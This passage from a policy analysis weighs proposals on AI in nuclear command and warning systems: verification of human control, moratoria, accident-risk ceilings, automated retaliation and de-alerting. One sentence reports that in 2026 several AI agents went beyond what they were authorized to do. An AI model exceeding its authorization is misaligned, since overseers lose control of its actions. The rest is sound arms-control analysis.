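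The United States, Britain and France could build on the promise by clarifying which actions they consider "critical to informing" a decision, and whether these include discarding a sensor track or forecasting an attack. They could do this without a new treaty, an agreement with Russia, or revealing how any program works.

### What one state could show another

None of these commitments has a verification system. The closest thing to one is the General Assembly's request that nuclear-armed states voluntarily tell relevant forums how they put human control into practice, "without prejudice to national security". The third revision of the NPT document would have added a session on each nuclear-weapon state's national report, for which a UN office would have collected questions from other members in advance. Delegates could have used the session to ask how a government defined human control,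 but the document was not adopted. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

Inspectors can count missiles, but software is harder to verify because it is easy to copy, hide and change. A state that let a rival examine its warning software would also show the rival how to deceive it. Even with complete access to one system, inspectors could not rule out a second.

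How much proof a rival needs depends on the promise. Leaders usually have strong reasons to keep the launch decision in their own hands, so a rival can believe a promise to do so with little proof. A promise to have people check every warning carefully is harder to trust, because skipping the check saves minutes and nobody abroad would notice.

Governments could still exchange written procedures, including who must approve a change in alert and who can stop it. They could also invite foreign officers to a mock warning centre, simulate an attack and let the visitors watch how the staff tested the evidence. A government could choreograph such a demonstration, which would show only how the staff behaved on one day with a system built for visitors. But it would give each side a concrete idea of what the other meant by human control.

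A government could also publish how many warnings its software raised each year and how many of them people rejected. Hart and Goldwater published similar figures in 1980, on how many times NORAD's officers had met to discuss sensor readings. If officers had accepted all of several hundred warnings, foreign experts would have reason to ask whether anyone was checking them. But the figures would be hard to verify, and a government might fear that a high number of rejections would make its sensors look weak.

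A state could also commit itself to a particular version of its software without revealing it. Engineers would combine the complete software, S, with a long random number, r, and run both through a cryptographic hash function, H, which turns a file of any size into a short code:

h = H(S, r)

The state would give h to its rival and keep the software S and the random number r secret. The rival could not work backwards from h to S, and r would prevent it from testing guesses about the software. After a false alarm, the state could show S and r to an examiner whom both sides trusted. If the examiner calculated the same h, the software would be the version the state had committed to before the alarm, because finding a different program that produces the same h is practically impossible.

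This would not prove that the warning centre had been running S. To prove that, the examiner would need access to the centre's computers or to records that nobody could have altered, and many governments would refuse. The method also suits frozen models much better than self-learning ones. A state that updated its software twice a year would hand over two codes a year, and engineers could keep a copy of each version. If the system learned continuously, every change to a parameter would produce a different code, and the state would have to preserve the exact version that was running when the alarm began.

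## Proposals to delay or limit integration

A government that has promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use can still install learning systems almost anywhere in its warning network. Some researchers want to keep certain software out of NC3 for now, or to admit it only if it meets a safety standard. Their critics expect learning systems to make nuclear forces safer and think a general delay would leave known dangers in place.

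### The argument for caution

The argument for waiting combines four claims:

1. Nobody can yet establish in advance how often a learning system will make a serious mistake.
2. Nobody can reverse a nuclear launch.
3. People cannot reliably catch a machine's mistakes within a few minutes.
4. Governments can get most of the benefits of AI from less critical uses, or by adopting it later.

If all four are true, a government that relies on a learning system for missile warning takes a risk it cannot measure and gains little in return.

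Mistakes are hard to measure in every learning system, though not equally hard. For a frozen missile-warning model, engineers can put an upper limit on false alarms in ordinary conditions, but not on missed launches or on false alarms in a major nuclear crisis. For a self-learning system, that limit is no longer valid once the software changes. In 2026 several developers' AI agents went beyond what they were authorized to do, but these were general-purpose agents with access to tools and networks, so the incidents are weak evidence about a program that only scores missile tracks.

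A missile cannot be recalled after launch, whether a faulty chip or a faulty model caused the launch. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to set very high standards for all warning software, but not to single out software that learns. It also does not apply to the steps that come before a launch. Bombers can return to base, although the other side may already have reacted to their departure.

The claim about human checks is too strong. The American officers of 1979 and 1980 recognised within minutes that warnings of an attack were false, but the Patriot crews, who had less time and less independent evidence, did not catch their system's errors. Self-learning software is harder to check because an officer cannot see how it reached a result. If it also keeps learning while in use, the officer's experience of its past mistakes goes out of date.

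The weakest claim is that most of the benefits of AI are available outside the warning chain. Alice Saltini, a specialist in AI and nuclear decision-making, supports it in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025). She thinks AI is most useful in narrow functions with backup systems and human oversight. In training and war games, even a model's tendency to invent things could help, by presenting officers with situations they did not expect. But only software in the warning chain can reduce the number of false tracks that warning officers have to review, so using AI in training will not provide that benefit.

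Together, the claims make a strong case against self-learning systems that classify attacks or advise leaders, but a much weaker one against a filter that no longer learns and whose results officers can compare with the raw readings.

### A moratorium

In a commentary aimed at a 2023 NPT meeting, Saltini called for a moratorium on neural networks in critical NC3 systems. She wanted all nine nuclear-armed states to join, but thought the five that the treaty recognizes could begin the discussions. The moratorium would not affect the hand-written rules already in use. Her reasons were that neural networks are opaque, that they can produce false detections with high confidence, that adversaries can manipulate them, and that engineers would have to train them largely on simulated attacks.

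She illustrated the danger with an imaginary war over Taiwan in 2029. An American warning model that has never misclassified a test launch reports a salvo of Chinese submarine missiles. An officer assesses the report but has no time to verify it, and the United States launches a counterattack. The warning turns out to be false. Nobody can explain the error, though some people suspect an unusual combination of a submarine drill and atmospheric conditions. It is plausible that a model with a perfect record on test launches could fail this way, since the tests would not show how it behaved in strange weather. But the story leaves out the radars, which should have detected a real salvo before it landed.

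The commentary gives several conditions for ending the moratorium. The strictest is that neural networks become "fully explainable". Elsewhere Saltini would accept either an agreed set of criteria for deploying them or substantial improvements in their reliability and in people's ability to interpret them. In her 2025 paper she writes that no current technique can make large models interpretable without some loss of performance. If that remains true, the strictest condition would turn the moratorium into a permanent ban on the most capable models. If agreed criteria are enough, governments could lift the moratorium without any technical progress by agreeing on weak criteria.

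By November 2023, Saltini had narrowed her proposal. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini 2023) recommended a moratorium on high-risk models only, until the nuclear-weapon states agreed on a comprehensive framework for assessing risk. For other models, she wanted governments to negotiate about human control while unofficial experts worked on practical ways to ensure it. The narrower version avoids banning harmless uses, but governments would first have to agree on which models are high-risk.

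Saltini's precedent is the American moratorium on nuclear tests in 1992, which gave the government time to develop alternatives to explosive testing and helped it support a test-ban treaty. A pause on AI integration would be harder to verify, because no instrument can detect a neural network inside a command centre the way seismometers detect distant nuclear explosions. The precedent also shows that a pause can outlast the negotiations it was meant to support, since the United States signed the treaty in 1996 but never ratified it.

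A moratorium might also require governments to remove software. It is unclear whether the machine learning in the Space Force's new data-processing software includes neural networks. If it does, the United States would have to switch those parts off or negotiate an exemption. Other governments would probably ask for exemptions too.

### A ceiling on the chance of accidental launch

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) recommends that the United States and China agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, for example 1 in 10,000,000 per year. Each government could use whatever technology it liked, as long as the probability for its whole system stayed below that maximum.

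Saltini and Pan took their approach from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators originally prescribed particular safety features, such as backup systems, without calculating how likely each kind of accident was. A 1975 study showed how to estimate those probabilities. Regulators did more of this work after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and in 1986 they set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan explain the approach with an example from skydiving, in which the regulator requires the parachute to open above 5,000 feet and leaves the manufacturer to decide how.

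The main tool is an event tree. Engineers start with something going wrong, such as a model reporting missiles that do not exist, and then estimate the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this happens once a year. Backup systems fail to correct it one time in 1,000, operators fail to notice one time in 100, and a leader who receives the warning orders a launch one time in 100. The yearly chance of an accidental launch is then

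1 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

which is exactly at the ceiling.

That calculation uses the same failure rates on every day of the year. Suppose instead that the country spends 1% of its time in a severe crisis, when each of the three safeguards fails one time in ten. The crisis days alone add

0.01 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

so the total risk is about a hundred times the ceiling, and nearly all of it comes from three or four days a year. Engineers have the least data about exactly those days. Safeguards that are independent in normal times may fail together in a crisis, when jamming degrades the sensors, officers are exhausted and leaders expect an attack.

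Confirming such a low figure from direct experience would take 30 million years without an accidental launch, by the 3/n rule of thumb. The record since 1945 is compatible with any worldwide risk up to about 4% a year. Saltini and Pan's broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war, is therefore hard to check, because nobody knows what the risk is without AI. But if engineers replace one part of a system and leave the rest alone, they may be able to estimate whether the change makes false warnings more or less likely, even if they cannot calculate the overall risk.

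Saltini and Pan acknowledge much of this. They write that such methods have trouble with human and organisational failures, and that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence or may find that even the lowest achievable figure is too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show that a promise of human control is not enough. Reactor regulators kept their requirement for several layers of protection for similar reasons, and Saltini and Pan want the same for nuclear command.

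The two proposals conflict in one respect. Saltini and Pan warn that excluding certain types of advanced AI can create "a false sense of security", because doing so does not guarantee a low risk of accidents. The same criticism applies to a moratorium on neural networks. A government could combine the two approaches by excluding high-risk models until it had credible evidence that they would not raise the estimated risk.

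A ceiling on the risk of accidental launch would also not cover much inadvertent escalation. If a false forecast leads one government to disperse its bombers and a rival responds with a deliberate strike, no safeguard against accidental launch has failed. Engineers would need a separate event tree for changes in alert level, including estimates of how a rival would react.

### Tests, research and "firebreaks"

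The other proposals do not include bans. The Federation of American Scientists published a plan for a US assessment of the risks of using AI in NC3 and nuclear warhead maintenance. Four Pentagon bodies and the agency responsible for the warheads would write the assessment. Evaluators would measure how often a model invents information when given data like those it would process in service. They would also test it with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate attacks on the software and its users.

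These tests would be much more informative than a laboratory accuracy score, and the United States could begin them on its own. But the plan sets no pass mark and does not require the Pentagon to reject software that does badly. Strategic Command, which would be one of the main users of the software, would also help carry out the assessments. The plan would give the Pentagon's AI office and its research agency, DARPA, a role in the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees American nuclear modernization. This would add technical expertise to the council but would not make the assessments independent.

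Rautenbach's recommendations focus on the evidence that governments lack. He does not think the problem has a complete solution, but he wants funders to support experimental wargames, research on nuclear risk and international work on governing AI. He also thinks one country can reduce the danger by acting alone. Better evidence would improve every other proposal, but a military could still install a system before the research was finished.

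The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* project is meant to produce more specific recommendations than earlier ones, which its organisers describe as "tentative and scattershot". The network is working with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab to draw up a menu of safeguards. They plan to test these in tabletop exercises for the United States and then discuss them with experts on other nuclear-armed states. Their announcement describes this method but does not yet propose particular safeguards.

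| Proposal | What it would forbid | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on neural networks | Neural networks in critical NC3 systems | Agreed criteria for using them, or models that are much more reliable and easier to interpret |
| Moratorium on high-risk models | Only the models that states class as high-risk | An agreed framework for assessing risk |
| Ceiling on accidental launch | Any system, with or without AI, whose estimated risk is too high | Nothing, but a government could change the system until it passed |
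| American risk assessment | Nothing automatically | No restriction to end |
| Rautenbach's research programme | Nothing | No restriction to end |
| Firebreaks | Nothing specified in the announcement | Depends on the safeguards chosen |

### Three uses compared

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, objects to treating AI in nuclear forces as a single subject. He notes that the people who write reports in nuclear command centres almost certainly use word processors with autocomplete, a form of AI that worries nobody. At the other extreme, no serious proposal would let a computer decide to launch. For uses between these extremes, he lists six conditions that make a use less risky. The table applies these conditions to three uses, based on judgements from public information.

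| Condition | Predicting equipment failure | Filtering false tracks | Recommending a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | Usually | No | No |
| Businesses use something similar | Yes | Partly | No close equivalent |
| People have time to review the result | Yes, often weeks | A few minutes | A few minutes |
| Later evidence shows whether it was right | Usually | Usually | Rarely |
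| Staff can work without it | Yes | Yes, with more false tracks | Yes, if they keep practising |
| Other safeguards can limit a failure | Yes | Yes, if radar data stay separate | Few, once a leader has acted |

Lin says a use makes more sense the more of these conditions it meets. He does not convert them into a score, because they measure different things.

Predicting equipment failure meets nearly all of these conditions. If the software wrongly predicts that a part is about to fail, technicians waste a part. If it misses a failing chip like the one that caused the alarms of June 1980, they are no worse off than without the software, provided they have kept up their ordinary inspections. Even a self-learning version might be acceptable with care. When technicians replace a part early, they do not find out whether it would have failed, so they would have to test some of the removed parts.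 A moratorium limited to critical systems or high-risk models would probably allow this use.

The proposals conflict on filtering false tracks. The earlier moratorium would forbid a filter that used a neural network but allow one built from simpler methods, such as decision trees. The type of model is a poor guide to the danger, because the simpler filter could still misjudge a new missile, leave its mistakes out of the archive and mislead officers who had learned to trust it.

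A ceiling on the risk of accidental launch might favour the filter, and could even require it where a rule about models would ban it. If the filter removed 80% of the false tracks, officers would see one-fifth as many. The chance of a false warning would fall as long as officers did not become more than five times as likely to mistake a remaining false track for an attack. This calculation somewhat overstates the benefit, because the filter would remove the easy cases first, and officers would have mistaken few of those for attacks. It also ignores missed launches.

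Using AI to recommend a response meets almost none of Lin's conditions. He considers AI better suited to tasks with a measurable result than to recommending courses of action or judging an adversary's intentions. Nobody could replay a crisis to find out what would have happened if the leader had ignored the AI's advice. To build an event tree, analysts would need the probability that a frightened president accepts a machine's recommendation, which no experiment can measure convincingly.

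Similar software would be less risky in peacetime, however, because planners using it to compare options could spend months checking the results and throw out the bad ones. Lin thinks choosing targets with such software is safer in advance than during an attack. A sensible restriction would therefore specify both when officers may use a program and what they may use it for.

### The case against waiting

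Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the experiments on automation bias, thinks many warnings about AI assume militaries will act against their own interests. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he points out that commanders want systems that work and that leaders want to keep control of nuclear escalation. The American military already tests its systems strictly, and its fear that it cannot fully validate AI is a major obstacle to adoption. If he is right, the people responsible for nuclear weapons already have strong reasons to reject dangerous software, and a moratorium would mostly delay useful software.

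Delaying integration could also lead to deaths. Existing warning systems depend on people who get tired, make mistakes and may have only minutes to think. Horowitz writes that faster recognition of a launch could give a leader time to reason more slowly and deliberately. McDonnell and colleagues also list longer decision time as a possible benefit of AI, along with safer and more secure weapons, nuclear forces that are more likely to survive, and better efforts to calm a crisis. The survival of forces may matter most, because a government that is confident its weapons would survive an attack has less reason to launch on warning. AI that helped it hide or protect them could therefore make a false alarm less dangerous.

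Lin adds that AI could strengthen human control. The United States continuously checks whether people who work with nuclear weapons are still reliable, looking for problems such as debt, drug use or mental illness. AI software could flag cases for a person to review, and could recognise authorised staff by how they walk. If such software prevented one unauthorised act, a general ban on AI would have made nuclear weapons less safe.

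The choice between acting now and waiting depends on how likely a hidden fault is. Suppose that new warning software would halve the yearly risk of a mistaken launch, r, if it worked as intended. Suppose also that there is a probability q that it has a hidden fault, in which case the risk is ten times as high as before. Adopting it lowers the expected risk if

(1 − q) × r/2 + q × 10r < r

which means that q must be below about 5%. If engineers can show this, waiting is the more dangerous choice. If they cannot, a pause is worthwhile only if someone uses it to find out more. The numbers are invented, but they show that both sides need an answer to the same question about hidden faults.

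During a delay, engineers could still gain experience with new software by running it on live data, hiding its results from the officers on duty, and comparing its answers with theirs. This would reveal the software's false alarms in ordinary conditions without exposing the officers to them. It would reveal less about automation bias, because the officers would not be using the software.

Horowitz's own theory gives some support to a delay. He thinks people tend to overestimate a new technology at first and so miss its errors, then may later trust it less than it deserves. The aim is for confidence to match performance, and he expects AI's effect on nuclear stability to change over time. A pause could prevent the most dangerous uses during the period of overconfidence. But he admits there isn't yet enough evidence to settle whether AI will make nuclear forces more or less stable, so nobody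 can say how long that period will last.

One objection to delay is that a country that waits may fall behind rivals that don't. Lin thinks agreements to limit AI in nuclear forces are fundamentally unverifiable, so a state that complied with one would have to trust that its rivals were complying too.

This is a serious problem for AI that threatens another country's second-strike capability, for example by finding its submarines. Horowitz doubts that this will be easy, because an attacker would need to follow many mobile launchers at once and hit them before they moved, and underwater sensors face limits on size, power and communication. But a moratorium on AI in NC3 would not cover submarine hunting, or one of Lin's examples, in which an AI system attacks satellites during a conventional war and the other side takes this as a threat to its nuclear forces.

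The objection is much weaker for a filter that reduces false alarms. The United States and Russia are each safer when the other's warning system makes fewer mistakes, so neither loses by letting the other adopt a filter first, unless the filter also makes a surprise attack easier. A government can therefore decide whether to delay such a filter based on the software's merits, without an agreement with the other side.

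Public attention is also limited. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers and policymakers are fixated on AI launching nuclear weapons and neglect more realistic threats. This criticism is fair to many headlines but less fair to Saltini, because the war in Saltini's scenario begins with a false warning and a human decision.

### Perimeter and automated retaliation

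Some governments might want more automation than anyone in this debate recommends. The best-known precedent is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once activated, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked its communications link to the leadership, and if the link was dead, it passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker. In most accounts that Horowitz cites, it could also fire rockets that broadcast the launch order. Specialists disagree about how the system functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. It may still be active in some form.

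A system like Perimeter could make nuclear war less likely in one respect, because leaders who are sure that their forces will retaliate have less reason to launch on warning. Perimeter was also designed to wait for explosions, so a false track on a screen would not have been enough to trigger it. But an accidental explosion during a communications failure could have produced a false signal of attack, and the official in the bunker would have had little other information.

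*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for an American "dead hand", a system that would automate nuclear retaliation. Supporters argue that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones leave too little time to respond to a first strike, and that an enemy would have less reason to attack if it knew retaliation was certain. Very few scholars accept this argument for removing people from the launch decision. A country with submarines at sea can usually deliberate for days or weeks before retaliating, and it can protect its chain of command by naming successors and building more communication links.

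Perimeter did not use machine learning, and a modern version would not need it, because a few hand-written rules could connect a seismic sensor to a launch order. A moratorium on neural networks would therefore still allow an automatic launch system, which is a strong reason to combine any restriction on models with a promise to keep people in control.

### Threats that a leader cannot take back

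Perimeter was defensive, but Schwartz and Horowitz studied whether a government could use automation to win a crisis it had started. Nuclear threats over limited aims are hard to believe, because carrying them out could mean national suicide. A leader who hands the decision to a computer makes the threat more believable, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window to show that he can't swerve.

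A test of the idea in Britain used an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, President Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO attack. British and American intelligence confirm that this automatic system is on.

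In September 2023, 800 members of the public each read about either an automated or an ordinary Russian nuclear threat. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than the other group did, and the chance of an accidental launch 13 points higher. They were also more likely to strongly oppose a NATO attack (20%, compared with 11%). Even so, between 42% and 47% of each group supported the attack.

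The original wording emphasised that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and its counterpart for a second survey of about 1,060 people in February 2024. Respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on support for a NATO attack was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 117 members of Parliament, who read about an automated and a non-automated Russian nuclear threat in random order. Support for a NATO attack was about nine points lower under the automated threat. But the members put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both cases, and did not think that automation made an accident more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less certain of their estimate for the automated system, or may have thought it would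 be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down.

The theory predicts that automation works by making a threat more believable. The result for Parliament supports the conclusion that automation works, but not this explanation. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* reports that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, which fits the results for the public better than those for Parliament. The Parliament sample was also small, and members who saw both versions could easily notice what had changed. Most importantly, all respondents read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. In a real crisis, NATO would have to decide whether Putin had really given up control, and he would have good reason to bluff.

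The experiment still exposes a weakness in the claim that militaries will be careful because they want control. They usually do want it, but a leader who is losing a confrontation may gain something by appearing to give it up, and a reputation for dangerous software could be part of the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, but they want governments to prepare for rivals that might adopt them.

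Horowitz expects the greatest danger where governments doubt that their nuclear forces would survive an attack. Governments that are more confident in their ability to retaliate have less reason to take risks with automation. Voluntary restrictions are therefore hardest to obtain from the states where the danger is greatest. Lin likewise thinks that judging AI in nuclear command requires considering the forces it serves. He writes that a false warning would be less dangerous if a country gave up its vulnerable missiles in silos.

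## De-alerting: giving leaders more time

A false warning cannot start a nuclear war if people find the mistake before anyone can launch, or before anyone is willing to. De-alerting gives them more time to find it. The idea is decades older than the debate about AI, and it works the same way whether the false warning comes from a faulty chip, a stray test program or an overconfident classifier.

### From a change of plans to stored warheads

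The mildest measure is for a government to remove launch on warning from its war plans and stop rehearsing it, without changing any hardware. Its missiles could still leave their silos within minutes of an order, but the leader would wait for evidence that warheads had exploded before giving one.

Falcone and colleagues favour a variant called "decide under attack", which they credit to James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. The president could answer a warning with a delayed order, which the forces would carry out even if the president had died or communications had failed. If the warning proved false, the president would cancel the order. This deals with the main reason for haste, the fear that a president who waits will lose the chance to give the order. But it replaces approval with a veto, as Patriot's automatic mode did. Falcone and colleagues concede that an enemy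 might fake an attack on several systems and then cut communications so that nobody could cancel the order. They expect the delay and the remaining communication links to make this difficult.

Other measures change the weapons or where they are. Technicians can open a safety switch in each silo, so that a crew has to visit the missile before it can fire. Submarines can patrol farther from the other country's coast. In *NEW REPORT*, Global Zero, a group that campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, proposed putting American missile submarines on "modified alert", which would increase the time they need to launch from minutes to between 24 and 72 hours. The most drastic measure is to take the warheads off the missiles and store them elsewhere.

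The delays below are rough, apart from Global Zero's figure for submarines.

| Measure | Added delay | How another state could check |
|---|---|---|
| Drop launch on warning from plans | None in the hardware; the leader waits for explosions | Hardly at all, though exercises may give clues |
| Delayed order | Whatever the president chooses | Not at all |
| Keep submarines far from the other coast | Up to about 20 minutes of flight time | With difficulty, because submarines hide |
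| Open safety switches in silos | Hours | Inspections and seals |
| Submarines on modified alert | 24 to 72 hours | Inspections in port, but not at sea |
| Store warheads apart from missiles | Days to weeks | Inspections of missiles and storage sites |

A single figure for delay can mislead. Suppose 40 crews have to restore 400 silo missiles to alert, and each missile takes a crew three hours. The first 40 will be ready after three hours and the last after 30. The three-hour wait for the first missiles guards against a mistaken launch, but a government that fears attack will worry about taking 30 hours to restore them all.

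Checking has also become harder. New START allowed inspectors to count the warheads on selected missiles, but its inspections stopped in 2020 and the treaty has expired.

### Bombers and old missiles in 1991

The United States and the Soviet Union arranged the largest de-alerting so far in eight days, without waiting for a treaty or asking for inspections. On September 27, 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, along with 450 Minuteman II missiles that the United States was about to retire. On October 5 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, took Soviet bombers and about 500 land-based missiles off alert and confined his rail-based missiles to their garrisons.

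Many of the missiles were due for scrapping, so taking them off alert gave up little. The bombers are better evidence that de-alerting can last, because both countries kept them in service without returning them to routine nuclear alert. As a result, the weapons on high alert today are all on ballistic missiles. Bombers suit de-alerting because satellite images can show whether armed aircraft are waiting beside a runway, and crews can make the bombers ready again within a day or so.

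The 1991 steps left launch on warning in place for the newer missiles in silos. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other, but crews can restore the targets very quickly, and no outsider can tell whether they have.

### The 2015 plan and the United Nations

A commission led by James Cartwright, a retired general who had commanded American nuclear forces, went further in Global Zero's *De-Alerting and Stabilizing the World’s Nuclear Force Postures* (2015). Global Zero announced that the commission wanted the United States and Russia to agree urgently to drop launch on warning and then stand down their high-alert forces in phases. All nuclear-armed countries would later agree not to put weapons on high alert, according to The Simons Foundation's *Former Commander of U.S. Nuclear Forces and International Military Experts*.

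Dropping launch on warning first reduces the chance of a mistaken launch while the slower physical work of de-alerting continues. If a government instead stands down half its missiles but still plans to launch the rest on warning, a false alarm remains about as likely to start a war, although the first salvo would be smaller. De-alerting in phases also lets each side see what the other has done before taking its next step.

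Governments without nuclear weapons have pressed for similar steps. The De-alerting Group (2014), made up of Chile, Malaysia, Nigeria, New Zealand and Switzerland, wrote in a working paper for an NPT meeting that almost 2,000 warheads were ready for use within minutes. That is slightly fewer than SIPRI's estimate for 2026. A paper for the following year's review conference, published by the United Nations (2015), called on the nuclear-weapon states to lower alert levels and report every year on the operational readiness of their weapons.

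The Group is also behind a General Assembly resolution on decreasing operational readiness. The first version passed in 2007 by 139 votes to 3, with Britain, France and the United States opposed. The resolution does not appear in Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024), a full list of that year's disarmament texts. The closest text on the list is India's "Reducing nuclear danger", a long-running resolution whose aims include de-alerting. The Assembly adopted it by 124 votes to 50, with 11 abstentions.

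Most of the governments that support these resolutions have no nuclear missiles to take off alert. At the 2026 NPT conference, a call for lower alert levels was dropped from the drafts.

### A model of mistaken launches

How much would such measures reduce the risk? In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) tried to calculate the yearly chance that the United States or Russia launches nuclear weapons because of a false warning. They call this inadvertent war, though SIPRI's definition would make it accidental. Their model leaves out escalation in which each side reacts to the other's precautions.

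Their method is a fault tree, which starts from the disaster and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. For each kind of false alarm i, the model multiplies three quantities and then adds up the results:

λ = Σ xᵢ × pᵢ × qᵢ

Here xᵢ is the number of such alarms a year, pᵢ the probability that one reaches the leader as a serious warning, and qᵢ the probability that the leader then launches. If alarms arrive at random, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in a year is 1 − e^(−λ).

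The alarm rates come from NORAD's records for 1977 to 1983, when its staff investigated between 43 and 255 possible threats a year, including the 78 that Hart and Goldwater counted for 1979. They held either zero or two threat assessment conferences each year. In the model, a warning in normal times becomes serious only if two types of sensor agree. In a crisis, a single reading can be enough if nobody explains it in time. The model puts the yearly chance of a crisis between zero and 6%, most likely 2%, and the length of each crisis at 13 to 30 days. These figures rely heavily on the Cuban missile crisis. The model also includes terrorist nuclear attacks that one side mistakes for an attack by the other, but they add little to the total.

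Because most inputs are uncertain, the software drew 10,000 random combinations of them. In the main version, a false alarm can lead to a launch at any time. The median estimated risk was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. About half the mean risk came from calm periods. In a second version, leaders never believe an alarm outside a crisis. Its median was 0.3% and its mean was 1%, with an interval from 0.001% to 5%.

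Barrett and colleagues then tested two ways to reduce the risk, each adopted by one country or by both.

| Change | Median yearly risk, launch possible at any time | Median yearly risk, launch possible only in crises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country keeps its submarines far away | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both keep their submarines far away | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country lowers its alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
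| Both lower their alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The comparisons deserve more trust than the totals, because the least certain input is how a leader would react. If leaders have faced n serious false warnings and never launched, the model draws the probability of a launch from the density

f(q) = (n + 1)(1 − q)ⁿ

whose average is 1/(n + 2). For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues count one such case, in January 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American submarine. With n = 1 the average chance of a launch is one in three. For crises they count no cases, so the average is one in two. These are statements of ignorance. One more harmless alarm in a calm period would lower the first figure to one in four, without any change in how leaders behave.

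A rough check suggests that the mean is too high. The model predicts about 2.7 crises a century and, in its second version, about one mistaken launch a century, always during a crisis, or roughly 0.4 launches per crisis. The world may have been that lucky in 1962, but the record can be explained without assuming so. As a different check, Barrett and colleagues point out that 37 years without a mistaken launch are compatible with any yearly risk up to 8%, which hardly narrows the range.

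They also acknowledge that they had no NORAD counts after 1983, treated Russia's warning system as equivalent to America's, and assumed that most inputs vary independently. They think the model may underestimate the total because it omits many ways the system could fail.

When Barrett and colleagues cut the rate of false alarms in their model, the estimated risk fell by a smaller proportion, because the model uses past alarms as evidence that officers dismiss them, and fewer alarms provide less of that evidence. The result does not show that a better software filter would make officers more gullible, though anyone considering such a filter could misread it that way.

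### Races, first strikes and inspectors

Critics of de-alerting fear that a crisis would set off a race to undo it. If two governments have stored their warheads, the first to remount them gains a temporary advantage, and each will see the trucks carrying the other's warheads. The toy model of mutual alerts has the same structure, but a de-alerted force starts at a lower level of alert and so has more levels to rise through.

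Cartwright and Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, say of their proposal to give up launch on warning, "With no need to re-alert, there would be no re-alerting race" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2015). This holds for their proposal because the missiles would stay ready, but it does not apply to removing warheads. Hoover Press' *De-alerting Strategic Forces* defends physical measures by arguing that existing forces already invite a headlong rush to higher alert in a crisis, and that planners could design de-alerted forces to reduce the danger. The argument is fair for bombers and submarines in port, which both sides would hurry to disperse. Planners would still have to show that their design slowed the rush, for instance by making each step back to alert take about the same time on both sides.

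Another worry is that weapons that cannot fire quickly may be destroyed before they can be used. Deaile and Mauroni (2015), in *The Need for Nuclear Alerts*, accuse Global Zero's commission of overlooking the strategic importance of a force on alert, and call its plan a stepping stone to disarmament. Global Zero does want disarmament, but that doesn't affect whether the measures would work. An earlier Global Zero study, quoted in Eurasia Review's *US Asked To Abandon Cold War Nuke Strategy*, claims that de-alerting would make weapons more likely to survive an attack, because the attacker would first have to prepare its own weapons, which would give extra warning.

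Who is right depends on where the weapons are. Suppose an attacker secretly keeps ten missiles ready, with ten warheads each, and needs two warheads to destroy a silo. It could destroy 50 of 400 silos, which would gain it little. If the defender had moved its warheads to three depots, the same missiles could destroy all three depots many times over. Opening safety switches in silos is therefore much safer than central storage, unless the country has submarines at sea that can retaliate. Barrett and colleagues identify a related problem with keeping submarines far away. If one side came to rely on the distance, the other could move a submarine close for a surprise attack.

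A country can also try to reduce its adversary's fear of attack. *False alarms, true dangers* (Barrett, 2016) recommends that the United States consider visible changes to its forces that would make them less of a threat to Russia's ability to retaliate. This might reduce the pressure on Moscow to launch quickly, even if Russia refused to de-alert.

One response to weak verification is to keep the timing of de-alerting secret. Pavel Podvig is sceptical of physical de-alerting that others can observe, because an adversary could attack when the missiles were not ready. Barrett and colleagues report that he has suggested each country keep its forces off alert most of the time but hide when it does so. An attacker would then have to assume that every missile was ready. He has also argued for giving up launch on warning itself, which needs no inspections and does not make any weapon easier to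 destroy.

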